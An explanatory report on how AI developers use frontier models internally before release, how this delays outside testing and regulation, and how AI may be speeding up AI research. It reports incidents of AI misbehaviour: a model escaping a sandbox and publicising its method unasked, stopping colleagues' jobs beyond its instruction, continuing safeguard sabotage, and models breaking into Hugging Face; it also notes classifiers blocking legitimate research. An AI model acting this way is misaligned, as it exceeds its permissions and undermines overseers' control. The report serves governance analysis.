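# How AI developers' early access to their own models leaves regulators, researchers and other firms behind

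## From a developer's first internal use to outside response

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Once a version of a new model works well enough, the developer's own staff can start using it. Everyone else has to wait, including researchers who test models for dangerous abilities, firms that build products on them, officials who write rules, and people who defend computer networks.

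Internal use, or internal deployment, means using a model inside the company that built it, before or without releasing it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside these companies, and think some may never be released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes internal use from development because the system is already performing tasks and producing value for its owner. The developer may then offer the model only to outside organisations it chooses, which is a limited release, or to almost anyone who pays or signs up, which is a public release.

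### The stages of a model's life

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a good case to follow because the company published dates and admitted what it had learned late. Both are in the model's *System Card* (2026), the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

Developers save versions of a model, known as checkpoints or snapshots, as they train it. At this stage, the people who know anything about the model are mostly those training it. Early signs in the training of Mythos Preview suggested very strong general capabilities, which worried Anthropic enough that it added a 24-hour review. During that time, it kept the first usable version away from its internal coding agents and let only a small group examine it. The testers replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, and security specialists tried to get the model to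 steal its own parameters. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, meaning consistent aims at odds with the developer's, and recommended going ahead. Internal use began on 24 February.

Through internal use, the company soon found problems that the review had missed. In a test of one early version, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed computer and send the researcher a message. The model did so and then, unasked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Another time, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped all the similar jobs that colleagues were running. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with early versions, and concedes that it did not know the level of risk when it first began using those versions. It discovered the most concerning behaviours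 only by monitoring internal use. The company says that bad behaviour was rare, so finding it took many sessions, and that automated tests could not convincingly imitate the very long sessions in which it tended to occur.

Staff also learn from using the model which jobs they can hand over to it and roughly how much uplift it provides, meaning how many times faster they work with its help. If a ten-hour job takes five hours with the model, the uplift is two. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

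Outside testing follows internal use or overlaps with it. Testers often receive a checkpoint instead of the final product. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as cyberattack, loss of control, and chemical or biological weapons. Such testing can reveal new information about a model. For example, in external evaluations that began with a script of the model already sabotaging a safeguard, Mythos Preview continued the sabotage more than twice as often as earlier models had.

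On 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, Anthropic announced a limited release to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive cybersecurity only. It decided against a public release because attackers could also use the model to find software flaws. Partners in such a release learn what a model can do on their own systems, which the developer may never see.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a better example of the step to public release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, followed by internal and external attempts to jailbreak the model. When the model launched in September, it went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow "in the coming days", Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted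 testers got its strongest cybersecurity functions. At least one customer had access even earlier. On the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, an executive of the legal-software firm Harvey describes the firm's early testing. Outsiders therefore get access at different times, and the public may get less than the whole model. Anthropic had made this limit on public access explicit earlier in the year, when its system card (Anthropic, 2026) presented Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model.

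Outside assessment begins on a large scale only after a public release. Users report faults, researchers publish analyses, journalists investigate and competitors probe for weaknesses. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces none of these signals. Outsiders then respond, perhaps with a new rule, a change to a hospital's purchasing terms or urgent software repairs. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can still alter or withdraw it at this point, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

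### The timing condition

Four intervals describe this sequence. The day counts in the table are invented, and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-use period | Time between a model's first internal use and its public release | 70 days |
| Access lag | Time between first internal use and a given outsider's first access | 60 days |
| Assessment time | Time the outsider needs, once it has access, to find out what the model can do and what risks it poses | 28 days |
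| Response time | Time needed to agree on and carry out a measure once the assessment is known | 14 days |

Pre-release governance is any outside check or condition that takes effect before a model reaches the public. If the release date is fixed, it works only when

**(date of outside access) + (assessment time) + (response time) ≤ release date.**

In the example, the developer starts using the model internally on day 0, an outside body gets access on day 60, and the public gets access on day 70. The outside body finishes its assessment on day 88, and the response is in place on day 102. This is 32 days late because the assessment and response take 42 days, and the outside body gets access only 10 days before the public.

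One remedy is to give the outside body earlier access. With the other figures unchanged, it would have to start by day 28. But it would probably be studying an unfinished model, and its findings might not hold for the final one. Developers face the same problem in their own testing. Anthropic ran its slower biological-risk studies, which needed human experts, on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview, and used automated comparisons to argue that the final version had similar capabilities.

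Faster work is another remedy, though in this example speeding up only the assessment or only the response would not be enough. The process would still end on day 88 with an instant response, or on day 74 with an instant assessment. Both have to be shortened, from a combined 42 days to 10. Response time is perhaps easier to cut, because officials can decide in advance how they will act on a given finding. Hurrying the assessment makes it less thorough. Anthropic concluded in a retrospective on its 24-hour review that the short window had encouraged testers to focus on the most blatant failures.

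The remaining remedy is to let outsiders postpone the release, here to day 102. Developers do change release plans in response to test results, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public. But Anthropic made that decision itself, and notes that its safety policy did not require it. An outside body would need legal or contractual power to force a developer to do the same. Combining the remedies would also satisfy the condition, for example with access on day 40, 35 days of work and a five-day postponement.

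The sum treats assessment and response as consecutive, though in practice they can overlap. It also takes public release as the deadline, which is right for harms that need public access, such as misuse by strangers. For harms that arise inside the company, the deadline is day 0, so an outsider whose access starts later has already missed it.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

The worry that control comes too late is much older than these models. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave its classic statement in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, society can still control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

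*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out two conditions for avoiding harm from a technology. Someone must know that the technology does harm or will do so, and it must still be possible to change it in a way that prevents the harm. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later the harms were plain, but by then too much else depended on cars. Collingridge called this growing dependence entrenchment.

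Since people cannot predict a new technology's effects, Collingridge advised them to favour decisions that are easy to correct, where they can discover a mistake quickly and undo it quickly and cheaply. The time needed to discover and remedy a mistake is very nearly assessment time plus response time. Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, and that nobody can judge how much of it to buy without some of the foresight that Collingridge rules out. Croy thinks knowledge arrives by degrees, so most technologies are somewhere between having unknown effects and being too entrenched to change easily. His objection seems right, and it applies here, since a few weeks of testing can yield partial but usable knowledge.

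Experience since 1980 has also been better than the bleakest reading suggested. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, credits industrial democracies with considerable success, especially where a new technology caused harm in familiar ways, such as through known pollutants. Civil aviation also became very safe, helped by redundant safeguards and a small number of competent operators. The same article counts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the harder cases, and a general-purpose AI model fits that description fairly well.

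The "pacing problem" is the related claim that law moves more slowly than technology. The writer Larry Downes wrote in 2009 that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects reasons for the lag. Rules tend to describe a technology as it was when they were drafted, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. In one example, Congress tied the compliance requirements of a US clean-air law to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for changes to that standard, although the same law required the regulator to update it periodically. Marchant's proposed remedies include faster rule-making and sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it.

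Adam Thierer, a sceptic about early regulation, regards Collingridge's dilemma as more or less the same as the pacing problem, with an implied call to control technologies early. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), he complains that people who call for this rarely supply a detailed blueprint, and he expects societies to adapt and "muddle through". The complaint is fair. A proposal for pre-release governance should at least specify who gets access, on what day, and how long the rest will take.

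In terms of the timing condition, the pacing problem concerns response time. Collingridge's dilemma concerns both assessment time, which is long because a technology's effects appear only once it is widely used, and the growing difficulty of responding after release. Access lag has no real place in either account, because both treat early ignorance as something everyone shares.

### Information asymmetry

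That assumption is open to challenge. Liebert and Schmidt (2010) find in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that the dilemma rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and who has the power to act. The dilemma also treats the would-be controller as an outsider who takes no part in developing the technology. The think tank Demos Helsinki allows in its explainer, *What is the Collingridge dilemma*, that a technology's consequences may early on be "known only by those closely involved in development work".

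Economists and lawyers call this kind of situation information asymmetry. One party knows something that matters to both, and the other cannot readily find it out. The usual example is a used-car seller who has driven the car for a year. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators cannot reliably determine on their own which AI systems a company runs internally, what those systems can do, or what staff use them for. Regulators need this information to oversee companies, but they cannot compel companies to disclose it unless they already have oversight powers. Other industries have partly solved this problem. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must send regulators their trial protocols and results before and during testing.

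Unlike in Collingridge's case, part of the missing knowledge already exists. No carmaker in 1908 had a study of urban smog, but a developer that has used a model for 60 days has 60 days of incident logs, staff complaints and unexpected successes. Outsiders who arrive on day 60 have to reconstruct what they can of that record. The developer's knowledge is still incomplete. Anthropic's own staff were caught off guard by Mythos Preview, and nobody inside a company can observe how millions of strangers will use a model or how a hospital will fare when it relies on one.

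A developer can shorten outside assessment by sharing some of what it knows about its model. The Mythos Preview system card described the model in unusual detail, including failures that readers would have struggled to find themselves. Anthropic chose what went into it and published it on the day of the limited release, six weeks after internal use began.

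## How long developers have new models to themselves

Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally six weeks before the model's limited release. Outsiders can date few such intervals at both ends, because developers announce their releases but seldom disclose when staff began using a model. For most models, outsiders have to count from another event, such as the end of training or the first press report, which may fall months before or after first use. Estimates for models in general are therefore rough. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their most advanced models internally for "weeks or months" before a possible release.

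### The dated cases

The two longest intervals both come from OpenAI's earlier models, and neither is measured from first internal use. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research notes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI still had to turn the result into a usable assistant and test it, so its period of exclusive use was probably shorter than seven months.

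His other example is o1, which OpenAI trained to reason through a problem before answering. He counts ten months from November 2023, when the press reported on a project called Q*, to o1's release in September 2024. The actual period could be longer or shorter, because the research began before the press reported on it, and nobody outside OpenAI knows when it first produced a model that staff could use.

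OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Its executives said that "Alpha customers", including Notion, Shopify and Zoom, had been testing the model for "several weeks", according to Fortune (2025). This is the only clue to how long OpenAI's own staff had the model, but they presumably had it for at least as long as the customers.

Mythos Preview is much better documented. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, and the public learned of the model through an accidental data leak on 26 March. Anthropic then confirmed that it was already testing the model with "early access customers", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the limited release on 7 April, describes staff using the model heavily for research, security work and training other models, sometimes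 with little human involvement. The model was still not public four months after internal use began, as the essay *Beware delaying public deployment* noted in June.

Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June (Willison, 2026), 105 days after the first internal use of Mythos Preview. Anthropic rates the model underlying Fable 5 as modestly stronger than Mythos Preview on tests of autonomous work, so the public got a model of roughly Mythos Preview's strength after three and a half months. The public lost access three days later, when the US government imposed export controls, and regained it on 1 July, 127 days after that first internal use, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic mentions "extensive internal use during the pre-release period" of Fable 5 but does not seem to have said when that use began.

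The internal deployment section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is similarly vague, mentioning a period of restricted use between OpenAI's alignment tests and wider availability to staff as a coding agent, but giving no dates. The earliest firm date is 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had been evaluating Astra "over the past few days" and could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said it was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, so some internal work was evidently under way by then. The limited release came on 3 September,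 27 days after the announcement.

Some models have no release date. In a risk report published on 14 August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model it calls Model 2, which staff use "heavily" for coding, data generation and other work. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The risk report covered events up to 15 July, so outsiders probably heard of the model at least a month after staff had it.

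How much outsiders were missing is unclear. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. On Anthropic's general index of capability, however, Model 2 was ahead by only about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates the difference, because Anthropic may not have bothered to give an internal model a broad range of skills.

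| Model | Count starts from | Count ends at | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining | Public release, March 2023 | About 7 months | Shlegeris |
| o1 | First press reports of the project, November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 | About 10 months | Shlegeris |
| GPT-5.2 | Customers' first tests, undated | Public release, December 2025 | "Several weeks" | Fortune |
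| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Limited release, 7 April 2026 | 42 days; still not public after 4 months | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | First internal use, undated | Public release, 9 June 2026 | Unknown | Willison |
| Claude Model 2 | Latest date the risk report covers, 15 July 2026 | Disclosure, 14 August 2026; no release planned | Probably over 30 days | Mowshowitz |
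| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's statement about its evaluations, 7 August 2026 | Limited release, 3 September 2026 | Over 27 days | OpenAI |

An average of these figures would mean very little, since only the Mythos Preview count starts from a known date of first internal use. Even that date is only when Anthropic opened an early version to staff generally, after the 24-hour review. For Astra, the restricted period inside OpenAI may have lasted much longer, depending on which stage counts as first use.

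The end date can be just as hard to determine. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave Astra first to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems. Developers have also sometimes released models later in the European Union and Britain than elsewhere, or never released them there, so an official in Brussels may wait longer than the table suggests. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines these differences in 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

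No date of first internal use appears to be public for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2, the newest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI. There are signs that both companies already have much more advanced models internally. In late November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far stronger than the public ones, according to a Chinese summary of the article, IT之家's *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告* (2026). In one public example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to come up with an approach to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

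### Five causes of unequal access

Outsiders may still have less access than insiders after a model is released. A 2026 forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, calls this difference a "model access gap" and lists five causes, starting with the one its author expects to be most severe. The post is mainly about safety researchers, auditors and similar groups outside the companies, but the causes apply to other outsiders too.

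Under **non-release**, the developer never offers its best model, or offers it only to a few partners such as the military. In late June, when outsiders could not buy the strongest internal models, the author thought it plausible that Mythos-class models would be the last that almost anyone could buy, and when asked in the comments, put the chance of this at perhaps 10%.

One reader wondered how the companies could keep their revenue growing without selling better models. The author replied that for a while they could win more customers for their existing models, and raise money by showing investors the new ones in private. Another suggestion was to keep the largest model private and sell smaller ones trained on its outputs, a technique called distillation. The reader's doubt has held up fairly well so far, since Fable 5 came back on sale within days and OpenAI launched Astra two months later.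 But Model 2 shows that a company can still sell good models while keeping a better one to itself.

Deployment lag is the time between when a developer's staff get access to a new model and when the developer releases it. The author thinks this lag did little harm before Mythos Preview, because each new model was only slightly better than the last and outsiders could manage with the old one for a few weeks. The same wait does more harm when the new model is a bigger improvement or progress is faster.

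Some of Anthropic's safeguards apply only to people outside the company. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same parameters, but Anthropic gave Fable 5 extra classifiers, which are programs that check for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, or work on building frontier AI models. When a classifier is triggered in the chat app, an older model answers instead. Software that calls Fable 5 directly gets a refusal by default.

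The author did not expect safeguards to matter much, because outside safety researchers had not complained to him or her about them, and thought identity checks could solve the problem if it arose. But in the comments, one researcher called the cybersecurity safeguards "a huge issue" for work on controlling AI systems. Another, who does strategy research at the nonprofit Forethought, had used Fable 5 for about five days and found that it blocked requests "reasonably often", perhaps because the biology filter was misfiring. These are only anecdotes, but they come from people who were trying to do the work, and they are better evidence than the earlier absence of complaints.

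Anthropic says it made Fable's classifiers broad "in order to launch Fable more quickly" and planned to make them more precise afterwards. Strict safeguards can shorten the time a developer has a new model to itself, while leaving outsiders with a less useful model.

**Price and rate limits.** Outsiders may be unable to afford to use a model as much as the developer's staff do, or the developer may cap their use. The author expects prices to rise as models need more computing power, but hopes that philanthropists could pay for access, perhaps spending billions of dollars, if developers sold it without a markup. That might work for AI safety research, which has wealthy donors, but it would do little for a hospital or a small country's regulator.

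**Fine-tuning and similar techniques.** Staff can train a model further on the tasks they care about, and outsiders often cannot. The author doubts that this matters much, since a model that its developer has tuned well for internal work should also do well on related outside work. A commenter objected that outsiders also need to study models, and that fine-tuning and access to a model's internal workings matter much more for that. The objection seems right, so the ranking depends on what the outsider is using the model for. Fine-tuning may matter little to a law firm but be essential to a researcher checking whether a model is hiding an ability.

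Only non-release and deployment lag affect the dates in the table. The other causes can last as long as the model is on sale.

### Two estimates of the gap

Shlegeris measures the insiders' advantage in months of foresight. He estimates that a job at a frontier developer, with all the private information that comes with it, would be as useful to him in helping AI go well as knowing today everything he will know in roughly 2.5 months.

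He considers what an employee would learn about safety work, about what models can do, and about how they are built. He values the safety knowledge most, because companies publish very little about, for instance, how they train a model's character. Early news of a model's abilities matters less to him because, when he was writing, he thought companies usually released models soon after finishing them, though GPT-4 and o1 were large surprises. He puts technical secrets last, partly because open-weight models are not far behind and reveal much about how developers train their systems. There have been exceptions, such as the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which help to predict AI progress and which staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew before Google's DeepMind published them.

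The 2.5 months is Shlegeris's judgment rather than a calculation from these parts. He says it is close to the median view of the company employees he asked, and that he would like someone to do a proper survey.

The figure is also specific to him. He talks to researchers at these companies all the time and hears many rumours, so the gap is presumably larger for an official or a hospital buyer with no such contacts. He also deliberately leaves out the advantage of working with the newest model, which is a large part of what a developer gains from exclusive use.

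The forum post's author guesses that public models will "probably lag 3-6 months behind the best internal models", but does not explain the range. The interval between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 falls within it, at about three and a half months to the first release and just over four to the restored one. However, the author wrote during that episode and may well have had it in mind, so it is weak support for the forecast. The Astra case is also inconclusive, because OpenAI is known only to have had the model for more than 27 days.

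The two estimates are therefore compatible, since a well-connected outsider could be 2.5 months behind in knowledge and six months behind in the model they can use for work.

### What shortens the period and what lengthens it

Competition should shorten the time developers have new models to themselves, because a developer that holds back its best model loses sales to any rival selling a similar one. Shlegeris thinks that OpenAI was able to hold back GPT-4 for seven months because it was far ahead, and that it probably could not do so now.

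The record fits this view, though not neatly. The drop from seven or ten months to several weeks is partly due to counting from different events. GPT-5.2 is also an ambiguous example. OpenAI launched it after its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" amid worries that the company was falling behind. But Fortune points out that if customers had been testing the model for several weeks, it must have been finished before the declaration. Competition may still have hurried the launch.

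Rivalry can also be a reason to hold a model back. Once a model is public, competitors can use it for their own research or train their models on its outputs. Mowshowitz lists concern about speeding up others as one plausible reason for keeping Model 2 internal. Shlegeris expects a company to feel less pressure to release its models if it pulls clearly ahead, for example because its AI speeds up its research. It would then lose little by waiting and could keep its best systems for itself.

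In 2026 security became the main reason for delay. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, and OpenAI slowed the release of Astra for the same reason. The US government also imposed export controls on Fable 5 and restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June. The forum post predicts that government involvement will lengthen delays further, since governments move slowly and stronger models will need more vetting. Developers may offset some of this delay by speeding up their own tests, and they still have a financial reason to release.

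Some delays do not lengthen the exclusive-use period. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused the training of new models for two weeks, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI has confirmed that the pause covered some of Astra's training. A pause in training delays both internal use and public release, so it need not put outsiders further behind. The export controls may have worked partly in this way, because they applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, and *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that they may have delayed internal use too. The period grows when a measure stops the public from using a model but lets the developer keep using it, as Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview did.

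### What outsiders cannot know

All the dated cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and they are known largely through chance or a company's choice to disclose them. Without the leak, the public would have heard of Mythos Preview only when Anthropic announced it. Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic wrote about it in a risk report. The company told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions" of models it does not intend to release, but it did not say how many of them its staff rely on in their daily work. One of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was another unreleased system, which OpenAI has never publicly named and has since shut down. Outsiders could not date the start or end of OpenAI's exclusive use of it.

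Dates would not show how heavily staff used a model, either. A month would count as 30 days whether ten people tried out the model or it wrote much of the company's code. Access can also be uneven within a company. One commenter on the forum post thinks developers may eventually restrict their best models to a small group of employees, which would leave most of the staff without access too.

Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic removed passages from the published version of its Mythos Preview risk assessment to protect commercial information and to avoid helping people misuse the model. But a company seems to have little to lose by publishing the date its staff began using a model it has already announced, as Anthropic did in a single sentence for Mythos Preview.

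## Using unreleased models to get ahead of other developers

A developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. If the next model arrives sooner as a result, and rivals have no equally good tool, the developer gets further ahead with each new model. How much it gains depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and outsiders had very little data on that until 2026.

### How the research feedback loop works

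Much of the work of building a frontier model is running experiments. A researcher thinks of a change to the training method, writes code to try it on a small model, waits for the result, and keeps the change if it helps. The best changes go into the next large training run.

A new model can take over the parts of AI research that resemble ordinary programming. It writes the experimental code, starts the runs, repairs those that crash and summarises the results. Researchers can then try more ideas each week, so they finish the next model sooner or make it better. They switch to that model once it works, and it can do harder jobs. Stix and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research, expected companies to give their models more authority over time, eventually letting them choose which problems to study.

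They illustrate the possible speed with a hypothetical company. Algorithmic efficiency improves when a developer needs less computing power to reach the same level of performance. They assume that it normally improves threefold a year, and that an AI system that does research raises this to ninefold. The company then makes a year's worth of progress in six months, since two threefold improvements make a ninefold one. This doubles the speed of progress, although they call it a tripling. Tripling the speed would mean a 27-fold improvement each year.

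A developer gains on its rivals only if its speed-up is larger than theirs. Suppose one company's research runs at twice its old speed and a rival's at one and a half times. Anthropic had exclusive use of Mythos Preview for 42 days before the limited release. In that time, the first company would make 84 days of progress at the old speed and the rival 63, so the lead would grow by 21 days of such progress. If both had doubled their speed, the lead would not have changed, but regulators and other outsiders would have had less time to keep up with either company.

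Stix and colleagues argue that this loop could run without anyone outside the company noticing. Outsiders have followed AI progress mainly by testing released models and tracking chip purchases and data centre construction. But they cannot test a model that a company keeps to itself, and a company that improves its models through better software does not need much new hardware. Rapid progress inside a company therefore "may not produce any externally visible warning shots". Even the company's own staff might struggle to keep up, because they would have a reason to replace each model with a better one before they had finished examining it.

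### What a three-month lag costs

The forum post *Model access for third-parties* sets out the arithmetic of falling behind. Let U(T) be the uplift from the best model at time T, and let d be an outsider's lag. The insider's advantage is then

**U(T) / U(T − d).**

If uplift grows exponentially, doubling every D months, this ratio stays constant at 2 to the power d/D. With a three-month lag, the ratio is about 1.19 if uplift doubles every year, and 2 if it doubles every three months. The absolute difference still grows. At a ratio of 1.19, an outsider has an uplift of 1.7 when the insider has 2, and 17 when the insider has 20.

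The ratio rises only if each doubling takes less time than the last. The post predicts this, and quotes figures from the AI Futures forecasting model, built by the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

| Forecast date | Expected stage of AI | Insiders' uplift | Uplift 3 months behind | Ratio | Uplift 6 months behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | Automated coder | 2.8x | 2x | 1.4 | 1.5x | 1.9 |
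| February 2029 | Better than top experts | 84x | 9x | 9 | 3.3x | 25 |
| May 2029 | Superintelligence | 1,700x | 84x | 20 | 9x | 190 |

These are forecasts for software research, and the author put question marks beside the two lagged figures for June 2028. The ratios rise steeply because of an assumption about doubling times. Between March and June 2028, uplift in the table grows at a rate that would double it in about six months, but a year later it doubles about every three weeks. The ratios of 9 and 20 depend on progress accelerating that sharply.

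The author also thinks that the table overstates the gap for most outsiders, because their work gains less from AI than software research does. The table is also a poor guide to the gap between rival developers, because they have unreleased models of their own. A rival's disadvantage depends on how its best internal model compares with the leader's. Two companies with equally good internal models have a ratio of 1 even if neither releases anything for a year.

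Other outsiders have no private model to use instead. Buck Shlegeris warns that once progress speeds up, a two-month delay in getting information could make much of an outside researcher's work irrelevant, even if the delay gets no longer.

### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic has published the most figures on how its own staff use AI. It reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI. In an October securities filing, it said that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level, and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

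Research does not speed up as much as coding does. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, argues that the eightfold increase implies that individual researchers work more than twice as fast, given standard economic assumptions. Not all of his colleagues agree. One reader replied that extra code may let a company test more ideas while finding good ones about as often as before. Quality is also a concern, because METR found in March that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing code changes that recent AI agents had written, according to its *Notes*. Anthropic's eightfold figure partly meets this objection because it counts only code that its staff merged.

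Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gives a broader measure. It estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. Claude did no category of work entirely alone, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

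Anthropic's models were estimating their own contribution, so the exact percentage may be inaccurate. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is more credible, if the method stayed the same. But a company could let AI lead a quarter of its work without producing better models any sooner.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data, to assess how much the company's AI development had sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on the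 index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though some researchers saw "signs of life" of fuller automation.

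In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out that doubling overall progress would require speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

Models improve because developers use more computing power and because better algorithms get more out of it. If computing power grows no faster than before, any speedup in progress has to come from algorithms. To double the overall rate of progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast if they used to account for half of it, or two and a half times as fast if they used to account for two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

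Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour. To make algorithms improve two to three times as fast, AI must therefore multiply researchers' labour by about four to nine. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because researchers find the easy improvements first and each new one takes more work. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 12.

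Her calculation explains how code output could rise 45-fold, labour perhaps tenfold and progress only twofold at the same company. It also shows how the loop could stall. The number of human researchers grows at roughly the old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to hold progress at its new speed. As she says, the tenfold estimate is still very uncertain, and the staff reports add little support. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a similar staff survey in a February risk report, partly because earlier research showed that people answer such questions inaccurately.

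Another possible explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that it got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, the blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR by pointing out that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason before answering. Coding agents were not yet good enough to explain that change. Anthropic had no such jump in 2024, but had one of similar size in late 2025.

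This is a serious objection to relying on the benchmark index alone, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. But METR also saw internal evidence that it could not publish, and judged that AI was the main reason progress remained fast. Readers have to decide how far to trust that judgment. METR took no payment from Anthropic. One member of its team received a job offer from the company during discussions and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

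OpenAI's data come from a different stage of development. In November it published the perplexity of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

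The suddenness of the change does not show that AI caused it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, proposes as "the null hypothesis to beat" that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president had described a model from about March as the product of two years of research.

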